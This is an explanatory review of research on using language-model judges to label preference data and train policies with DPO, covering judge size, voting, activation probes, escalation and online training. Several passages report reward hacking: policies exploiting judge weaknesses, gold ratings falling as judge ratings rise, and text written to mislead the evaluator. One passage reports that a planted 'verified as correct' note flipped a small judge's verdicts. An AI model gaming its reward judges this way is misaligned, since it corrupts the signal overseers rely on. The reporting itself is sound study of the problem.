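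A difference of 0.7 points would matter here. In another experiment with UltraFeedback, an early version of Tülu 3 averaged 55.7 before preference training and 57.3 after it with the best settings. If the averages are comparable, preference training added only 1.6 points, which limits how much difference the choice of judge could make.

The judge probably also affected which responses the policy was trained on. In the usual Tülu 3 procedure, the judge rates four responses, and the highest-rated one becomes the preferred response. The software picks the rejected response at random from those with lower ratings. Changing the judge can therefore change which responses are paired as well as how they are labeled. The experiment included no reward models trained on the five sets of ratings.

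### Three sizes of GPT-5

Oh and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with newer judges. They used GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and full-size GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, to label pairs for online DPO. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's preferred responses. Their main question was whether choosing pairs carefully beats choosing them at random, and these are the results for random selection:

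| Judge | Win rate over the starting policy | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | +0.31 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | −0.09 points |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | +0.09 points |

The middle-sized judge, GPT-5 mini, seems to have produced the best policy, but each judge also evaluated the policy it had trained, so the win rates of 58.1% from GPT-5 mini and 54.7% from GPT-5 are not directly comparable. GPT-5 might have given a lower win rate to the same policy.

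The accuracy figures share a scale, but they come from multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense. DPO hardly changed these scores, whichever judge was used, so they can't show which policy wrote the best responses. To compare the judges properly, Oh and colleagues would have needed people or a single independent evaluator to compare all three policies' responses to the same prompts.

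## Small judges with extra training or computation

A team that can't afford a larger judge may still get better labels from a small one. Fine-tuning on human labels often works, and a trained 4B judge beat an untrained 30B model at predicting citations. A team can also have the judge assess each pair several times, read its internal activations instead of its verdict, or send the pairs it is uncertain about to a larger model. Most experiments with these methods measure only label accuracy. The main study of activations also trains policies with DPO, but none of these studies trains a reward model on the improved labels.

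### Several judgments from a 27B model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested repeated judgments with DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from Google's Gemma-2-27B. They call it a generative reward model, but it writes out its assessments as a judge does. It works as follows:

1. The model writes principles, meaning the criteria that matter for this particular prompt.
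2. It criticizes the responses in the light of those principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
3. The software shuffles the responses and has the model start again, with new principles each time.
4. The software adds up each response's scores and prefers the one with the highest total.

Adding scores helps separate responses of similar quality. Two good responses might both get 8 in one judgment, but over 32 judgments their totals will probably differ. In another variant, a second 27B model predicts which critiques are correct, and the software counts only the half rated most likely to be correct.

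| Judgments per prompt | Average of four benchmarks | Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | 85.2 |
| 1, always taking the most probable token | 69.9 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 70.6 | 87.7 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 88.5 |
| 8, with the filter | 72.0 | 89.8 |
| 32, with the filter | 72.8 | 90.4 |

Going from 1 randomly sampled judgment to 32 added 3.1 points on average, but 2 of those points only made up for the loss from random sampling. Compared with the best single judgment, 32 judgments gained 1.1 points, which is less than the filter added.

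On Reward Bench, DeepSeek's versions of the same judge with 236 and 671 billion parameters scored 85.3 and 88.4 from a single judgment. The 27B version matched the largest one when it used 32 judgments, and scored higher than it with 8 filtered judgments. However, the larger versions didn't go through the reinforcement learning stage, and without that stage the 27B version scored 84.5, below both. The larger versions might also have improved with repeated judgments, but Liu and colleagues don't report those results.

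The small model did not save computation either. The 671B model is a mixture of experts with about 37 billion active parameters, so 32 judgments by a dense 27B model take roughly 23 times as much computation as one by the larger model, if the critiques are equally long. However, the 27B model needs far less memory.

Repeated judgments hardly helped on pairs where one response is objectively correct, raising accuracy from 59.5% with 1 judgment to 60.4% with 32. When the model was given the right answer, a single judgment was 91.6% accurate.

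Although voting needs no new labels, this judge's reinforcement learning stage used 237,000 examples with known preferences or correct answers. Before that stage, the judge learned to imitate critiques written by the larger DeepSeek-V2.5. The filter also learned from examples with known answers.

### Why voting stops helping

Voting helps on pairs that a judge usually gets right and does harm on the others. Suppose a judge is right about a given pair with probability q each time it is asked. The majority of k independent votes, with k odd, is right with probability

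P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k − j), summed over all j greater than k/2

If each vote has a 70% chance of being correct, taking the majority of nine independent votes raises that chance to 90%, but if each vote has only a 30% chance, the majority lowers it to 10%. A judge with a 70% chance on three quarters of pairs and a 30% chance on the rest would therefore improve from 60% accuracy with one vote to 70% with nine, and more votes could never raise it above 75%. The remaining mistakes are ones the judge makes repeatedly, so something in the prompt or the responses must be causing them. A reward model may be able to learn these mistakes if they follow a pattern.

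Voting reduces random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts from the same judge 86.6% of the time. About 3 votes were enough to raise this agreement to 90%, and 11 to raise it to 95%. But these figures measure the judge's consistency, and its majority verdict can still be wrong.

Extra votes also bring diminishing returns in accuracy. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, where judges checked whether reports and coding sessions met specific written requirements. They measured accuracy against human labels.

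How much voting helps depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If any two votes have an error correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled Qwen3 judges repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that includes many where the worse response looks better. The correlations were between 0.944 and 0.972. At 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent ones. Qwen3-1.7B duly scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. DeepSeek's judge may have gained more because new principles and a new order made its judgments less alike.

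Using several different judges lowers the correlation between their errors but doesn't remove it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56, even though they came from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. That panel was 72.0% accurate on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while its best member alone was 71.8% accurate.

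### Working out the answer

Extra computation can help much more if the judge uses it to solve the problem. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is correct. The model was 65.6% accurate when it answered immediately and 84.0% accurate when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning. The 84.0% was measured with the responses shown in only one order, and in 63% of cases the small model reached the token limit and had to answer before it had finished reasoning.

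The reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop. At that speed, one laptop would need about 135 days to judge 100,000 pairs. Data-center hardware would be much faster, but the judge would still have to generate thousands of tokens for each pair.

A larger model can do the reasoning for a small judge. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer for each prompt. Kev-4B, a model that gives probabilities for fixed options without writing any text, then checked whether each response agreed with the reference. This raised Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench from 66.6% to 88.0%. The method saves the most money when many responses share a prompt. With 16 responses, it cost about half a cent per prompt, compared with 8 cents for having GPT-5.6 reason about each response. The method works poorly for prompts without a single right answer. When Kev-4B had to pick which of four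 responses best followed precise instructions, it scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist of yes/no questions.

### Reading the judge's activations

A judge may compute useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for this information in the judge's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They tested 50 open judges on eight sets of human-labeled pairs.

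Each judge reads a pair of responses in both orders, and the software saves the activations from the point where the verdict would come. It then passes each layer's activations through the judge's own output layer to estimate which response is favored at that depth. A logistic regression probe learns from human labels how much weight to give each layer. For a judge with 40 layers, the probe has only 41 numbers to learn, and the judge stays unchanged.

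With the probe, average accuracy in the weakest quarter of judges rose from 50% to 65%, and their gap to the strongest quarter narrowed from 17 points to 8. The quarters are based on accuracy, not size, so this doesn't directly show that small judges catch up with large ones. Across all judges, accuracy averaged 57.7% for ordinary verdicts, 62.5% after averaging both orders and 69.4% with the probe. Averaging the orders, which doesn't require a probe, accounts for about 40% of the gain.

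Most of the benefit occurred where response length predicts the human label. The "length only" column in the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two responses.

| Pairs | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 80% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
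| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| Anthropic's dialogue pairs | 49% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

The probe may therefore have learned mainly about length. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy on LLMBar fell to 61.0%, and about half of its advantage over the verdict disappeared. A probe with access to more of the activations still reached 68.6%. Both results are well above the roughly 50% that probes reached with shuffled labels, so the activations contain some information about quality that the verdict doesn't reflect.

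Averaging over the two response orders did better than the probe on Anthropic's pairs, which many of the experiments on dialogue labels use, and it needed no human labels. The probe also had no advantage when judges rated one response at a time against written criteria. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the probe only where response length alone predicts at least 75% of human labels.

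The probe needs human labels on the same kind of pairs it will judge. Accuracy fell by 29 points when a probe was moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2. In a comparison with 256 human labels, average accuracy was 55.0% for the judge's verdict, 63.4% for the probe and 72.4% for judges fine-tuned on the same labels. A team that has the labels and can train the judge should therefore try fine-tuning first. In another comparison, taking the majority of five votes raised accuracy only from 56.8% to 58.1%, while the probe reached 68.2%.

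### Training policies on the probe's labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram then labeled the same pairs three ways, using the judge's verdicts, the probe's choices and human preferences, and trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The scores measure each policy's accuracy on held-out human-labeled pairs, not the quality of the responses it writes.

| Pairs and judge | Policy | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
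|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 9B judge | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, where the judge's verdicts were close to random, the probe's labels closed about 90% of the gap to human labels for the smaller policy. That test had only 80 pairs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. On RewardBench 2, the gains were between 1 and 3 points, and a second run of the last comparison showed no difference.

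A policy could also have done well on this test by learning which length to prefer, so the test is weak evidence that training on the probe's labels teaches a policy to prefer better responses. A classifier that sees only length scores about 80% on LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2, close to what most of the policies trained on human labels achieved. Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't run DPO on pairs where length is uninformative. On JudgeBench and Anthropic's pairs, the probe's labels were no more accurate than order-averaged verdicts, so there is little reason to expect them to produce better policies.

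### Sending uncertain pairs to a larger model

With escalation, a small judge labels the pairs it is confident about and a larger one labels the rest. The small judge has to be good enough that its confidence indicates when its labels are likely to be correct. In Subramanian's tests, Kev-0.8B scored near chance (54.0% on JudgeBench and 48.4% on LLMBar), while Kev-4B scored 66.6% and 71.8%. Going from 4B to 9B added 0.3 to 2.9 points across three benchmarks and two ways of asking.

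Changing the questions a judge answers sometimes helped more than doubling its size. In the checklist method, Kev-4B answers six general yes/no questions about each response and three to six more that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 writes for the prompt. This raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.1% on LLMBar, but only from 66.6% to 68.3% on JudgeBench.

To decide which pairs to escalate, Subramanian combined Kev-4B's direct comparisons, ratings and checklist answers into one measure of confidence. A pair went to Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, if this confidence was below a threshold or if Kev-4B changed its verdict when the order of the responses changed. Subramanian used 30% of the prompts to find the lowest threshold that came within a point of Opus's accuracy, then tested it on the other 70%. Subramanian repeated the procedure with two stronger first-stage judges,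 pplx-decider (a 27B model from Perplexity) and Jev (a commercial model of undisclosed size).

| First judge and benchmark | Alone | Share escalated | With escalation | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, JudgeBench | 65.3% | 67% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Kev-4B, LLMBar | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 91.7% |
| Kev-4B, RewardBench 2 | 68.5% | 16% | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| pplx-decider, JudgeBench | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
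| pplx-decider, LLMBar | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Jev, JudgeBench | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Jev, LLMBar | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |

With Kev-4B as the first judge, Opus judged most of the pairs in JudgeBench and LLMBar. Sending a random 67% of the JudgeBench pairs to Opus would have given 84.9% accuracy, so choosing pairs by confidence added less than 5 points. Kev-4B's confidence did not predict its mistakes well. On JudgeBench, a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

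The method also needs human labels or known answers to set the threshold. On RewardBench 2, the 78 items used to set it were easier than the test items, so too few cases went to Opus and accuracy was 17 points short. Subramanian recommends using a few hundred labeled items like those the judge will evaluate.

### What escalation costs

On JudgeBench, 1,000 judgments by Opus cost $13.33. Kev-4B's part costs about $0.47 at the price of a similar commercial service, with $0.18 for comparing the responses in both orders and $0.29 for the checklist. Sending 67% of the pairs to Opus adds $8.93, for a total of $9.40. Labeling 100,000 pairs would therefore cost $940 instead of $1,333, and label accuracy would fall from 94.4% to 89.5%.

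By the (2a − 1)² rule for random errors, each of the cheaper labels is worth about 0.79 of an Opus label, so the team would save only about 11% for the same amount of information, not counting the cost of the extra pairs it would need. With pplx-decider as the first judge, the cost falls to 43% of Opus's and each label is worth about 0.87 of an Opus label, so the same information costs about half as much as it would from Opus. On LLMBar, escalation from Jev cost 15% as much as using Opus throughout and was only 1 point less accurate.

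The calculation is too optimistic if the remaining mistakes are systematic, which escalation makes more likely because it doesn't correct the small judge's confident mistakes. Kev-4B has at least one weakness that a policy could learn to exploit. When Subramanian added a note to the wrong response saying it had been verified as correct, 32% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts changed, compared with 0.4% of Opus's. Escalation won't catch these errors if Kev-4B is confident in them.

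## Judges from 0.6B to 14B used during policy training

A policy has the best chance of exploiting a judge's weaknesses when the judge keeps comparing the policy's own responses throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested how much the judge's size matters in that setting, on creative writing. Their "generative reward models" are language-model judges that read two stories and write a verdict. Each verdict is used directly to train the policy, so there is no separate reward model.

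### From story votes to a trained policy

The experiment works as follows:

1. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, training it to pick the story with more votes. This is the gold evaluator, the stand-in for true quality.
2. The gold evaluator labeled about 21,800 more pairs.
3. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to predict those labels. The team trained two judges of each size. An answer-only judge learns by imitating the gold evaluator's verdicts. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before the verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict is right.
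4. A Qwen3 policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters writes two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compares each pair in both orders, the software drops pairs whose two verdicts conflict, and online DPO trains the policy on the rest. The policy then writes new stories, and the cycle repeats for about 460 steps.
5. Every ten steps, the policy answers a fixed set of prompts. The gold evaluator compares these stories with those from other runs and other points in training.

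A full run needs about 88,000 new pairs and 177,000 verdicts.

The comparisons in the last step produce Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A policy rated D points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points to 76%.

The story pairs come from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which tried to make Reddit votes a fair measure of quality. It kept only stories with at least 10 votes and required a clear vote margin between the two in each pair. The winning story also had to be the newer one, so that it couldn't have won by being online longer. Winners were longer than losers in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Careful selection mattered more than quantity, since a 1-billion-parameter reward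 model trained without the timing rule leveled off at about 65% accuracy despite having 395,000 pairs instead of 44,000. The votes still reflect Reddit users' tastes, and people also vote for social reasons.

### Why new responses are harder to judge

The judges learned from stories written by people but have to compare stories written by the policy, which change as it learns. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates this mismatch into two problems. The policy's responses differ from the dataset's at the start, and the difference grows during training.

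Their experiment at Google suggests that the mismatch significantly harms the policy. They trained two policies to summarize Reddit posts with online DPO. For one, a large PaLM 2 judge compared the new summaries. For the other, a reward model trained on AI labels of older summaries compared them. An AI evaluator preferred the reward model's policy less than 30% of the time. The fine-tuned judges in the story experiment may go out of date in the same way, as Afzali and colleagues think theirs did in online DPO.

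A judge's mistakes can also compound. If the judge slightly favors some feature, the policy's next stories will contain more of it, and the judge then compares those stories. With a fixed dataset, the responses stay the same whatever the judge prefers.

Two judges that are wrong equally often can still train a policy differently. Raychev and colleagues show why with the DPO loss. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better response than that of the worse one. A correct label gives a loss of −log σ(βΔ), and a wrong label gives −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of these two losses differ by

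β × (gradient of Δ)

A wrong label therefore does little harm when the two stories would push the policy in nearly the same direction, but a lot when the directions are very different. The judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, since the software drops those with conflicting verdicts. This may explain the study's results, but the team didn't have the data to test it.

### Judges larger than the policy

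The next table shows the results for a 4B policy. Each figure is the average of the run's five highest gold ratings. The figure for the 4B reasoning judge comes from subtracting the reported gap between the two kinds of judge.

| Judge size | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

Larger answer-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Going from a 4B to a 14B judge added 163 points, enough to win about 72% of comparisons. The 8B reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

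Each figure comes from a single training run. When Raychev and colleagues resampled the gold evaluator's comparisons, the differences between the two kinds of judge typically had a margin of error of about 50 points either way. The margins for differences between sizes are probably similar, so the step from 4B to 8B among answer-only judges (46 points) and the drop from 8B to 14B among reasoning judges (51 points) could be due to chance. The 163-point gain is less likely to be due to chance, although resampling doesn't measure how much results would vary if the training were repeated.

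The team also fitted a trend to all 16 runs, in which each doubling of judge size was associated with 136 more Elo points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The runs covered few combinations of sizes, since judge size varied only with the 4B policy and policy size only with the 4B judge. Between 4B and 14B, the actual gain per doubling was about 90 points for answer-only judges and 61 for reasoning judges. The steeper fitted trends must come mainly from the smaller judges, so they are a poor basis for predicting what a judge above 14B would add.

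A larger judge can partly substitute for a larger policy. The 4B policy trained with the 14B answer-only judge scored 1630, nearly matching the 1645 of an 8B policy trained with a 4B judge. The judge is needed only during training, while a larger policy costs more every time someone uses it, so the larger judge may be cheaper for a team that expects heavy use.

The best way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge depended on the kind of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total and an answer-only judge, an 8B policy with a 4B judge reached a rating of 1645, compared with 1513 for a 4B policy with an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge did better, by 1488 to 1402. The 8B policy's rating peaked after about 130 steps with the 4B reasoning judge, compared with about 320 for the 4B policy, possibly because the larger policy found the judge's weaknesses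 sooner.

The DPO coefficient β affected the policy's rating more than the judge's size did. In separate, shorter runs with an answer-only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's best rating from under 400 to 1122. All the size comparisons used a β of 0.02. A team should probably tune β before trying a larger judge.

### Other evidence on size

Two more studies found that larger judges helped when they scored the policy's new responses. Guo and colleagues used online DPO to train a PaLM 2 XS policy with each of Google's three judge sizes. The table gives the share of comparisons the policy won, as judged by Gemini Pro.

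| Judge | Against the starting policy | Against DPO on stored human labels |
|---|---|---|
| XS | 82% | 36% |
| S | 87% | 47% |
| L | 95% | 82% |

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with stored labels, people preferred the XS-trained and L-trained policies to the baseline about equally often. The difference is much larger here, especially in the second column. Some of it may come from Gemini Pro and the large judge having similar preferences, but human raters also scored the policy trained with the L judge higher, at an average of 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.41 for the one trained with the XS judge.

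A judge smaller than the policy can still be useful. On helpful dialogue, a PaLM 2 S policy beat its starting point 77% of the time when trained with the XS judge and 92% of the time when trained with the L judge.

*R-Align* estimates a smaller effect of judge size for newer models. It used Qwen3 judges to directly reward an 8B policy. The policy averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before training, 58.1 after training with an 8B judge, and 59.1 after training with a 14B judge. When the judges had themselves received extra training, the policy trained with the 14B judge also scored higher, by 1.8 points for one kind of extra training and 2.0 for another.

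Tao and Li found that a judge's size hardly mattered, but their judges labeled a fixed dataset similar to their training data. Size may matter more when a judge evaluates responses unlike its training examples. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the same judges in both situations.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

The answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and averages over five snapshots also favored it in seven of eight. However, at every size, the reasoning judge matched the gold evaluator's labels on human-written stories more often, so choosing by label accuracy would have meant picking the reasoning judge.

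| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | 141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4B | 8B | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | 193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | 243 | 189 to 343 |

The table uses the five-snapshot averages. The lead averages 107 points, and the interval excludes zero in five of the eight settings. In the other three, the direction of the difference is uncertain.

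The same thing happened when Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages of its training and trained a policy with each version. The version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later one that was 82.3% accurate. If both had made only random errors, each label from the later version would have been worth about 1.2 labels from the earlier one, by the (2a − 1)² rule. Either the later version's remaining mistakes did more harm, or the difference between the two runs was chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the team reports one run for each version.

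Longer policy training with a reasoning judge could also undo earlier gains. Between steps 320 and 460, the trained 4B reasoning judge gave its 4B policy increasingly high ratings, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they don't match the earlier ones.) At step 460, a policy trained with an untrained 4B reasoning judge had a higher gold rating, 542, but ten steps earlier it had trailed by 414 to 577. Because the ratings swing this much, a single checkpoint is a poor basis for choosing a judge.

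Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points from peak to final snapshot, and those trained with answer-only judges lost 60. Comparing peaks therefore assumes that a team can tell when to stop training. The researchers could find the peak because they had the gold evaluator, but a team without one would need human ratings at several points during training.

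*R-Align* reports a similar case with Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason about preferences. The two judges had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them), but the 8B policy trained with the 14B judge kept improving, while the one trained with the 32B judge got much worse. On that same benchmark, 59% of the 32B judge's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% of the 14B judge's. The 32B judge may have been relying on surface features, which a policy can produce without improving its answers.

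Accurate scores can even slow training down, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest case that it analyzes, reinforcement learning raises the logit of a response (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) at a rate of

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the average reward is 0. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, while the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%. The mediocre response's logit grows 16 times as fast as the best response's, and the policy may settle on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward that wrongly ranked the mediocre response last would avoid this. The analysis doesn't cover DPO, so it can't directly explain the story results, but it does show that the effect of an error depends on what the policy is already likely to write, which a test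 on fixed pairs can't measure.

### A different gold evaluator, a different winner

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar design, in which reasoning judges did better. The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from gpt-oss-120b's ratings of responses to general instructions. They then scored new responses from 0 to 9 while the policies were trained with reinforcement learning.

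The researchers trained some reasoning judges to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They trained others with reinforcement learning alone, like the judges in the story experiment. Agreement in the table is corrected for chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policy's gold rating during training |
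|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement with the gold evaluator on fixed examples again failed to predict the trained policies' ratings. The 4B judge that had imitated the evaluator's reasoning agreed with it slightly less often than the 14B answer-only judge did, but policies trained with the 4B judge received much higher ratings. Those ratings don't show that the responses were better, because the policies earned them largely by writing text that misled the evaluator.

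Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. The 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score, and running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policy.

The two studies disagree about reasoning, but in both, the most successful judges had learned by imitating how the gold evaluator reached its verdicts. In the story experiment, the evaluator answered without reasoning, and the answer-only judges imitated its answers. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the evaluator reasoned first, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse in both studies. The most successful judges may have shared more of the evaluator's preferences, including its mistaken ones. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own results. Neither study can settle whether reasoning makes a judge more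 useful, because that would require human ratings of the policies.

The findings on size are more consistent. In the second study, larger answer-only judges also generally gave policies a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B answer-only judge didn't prevent the decline.

### What the gold ratings measure

The gold evaluator matched Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Its accuracy on the policies' stories is unknown and could be much lower. Fein and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with an 8B reward model that was 78% accurate on human-written pairs. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. People preferred its top-ranked story 57% of the time and its bottom-ranked story 41%. Individual readers disagree more than vote totals do, which explains some of the drop. Even so, the best and worst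 of 64 stories should be among the easiest pairs to tell apart.

Raychev and colleagues also used another judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to check their main comparison. It compared stories from policies trained with answer-only judges and policies trained with reasoning judges, with each policy taken at its peak gold rating. The answer-only policies won 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). They won 17 of 40 when the training judges were 4B models and 25 of 40 when the training judges were 14B models.

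The check is inconclusive about which kind of judge is better, but the second judge's comparisons showed a much smaller advantage for the answer-only policies, if any, than the gold ratings imply. Based on those ratings, the answer-only policies should have won about 69% of the comparisons with 4B judges and 82% with 14B judges, or roughly 75% overall. The second judge may have been less reliable than the gold evaluator, which would pull its result towards 50%, or the gold evaluator may favor answer-only policies for reasons that other readers don't share. The researchers did no such check on the effect of judge size, so the measured gains from larger judges also depend on the gold evaluator.

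High ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The judge and the gold evaluator each receive only two stories for one prompt at a time, so neither can detect that the policy opens nearly every story the same way. A larger judge would have the same limitation. A team can find the repetition by reading a sample of the policy's outputs side by side.

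All the trained judges in the story experiment came from the Qwen3 family and judged only fiction. Stories have no correct answer to check, and tastes differ, so the gain from a larger judge could be different for factual questions or code. A team that plans to run a judge during training would learn more by doing short trial runs with two judge sizes and having people rate the resulting policies than by measuring either judge's accuracy on stored pairs.
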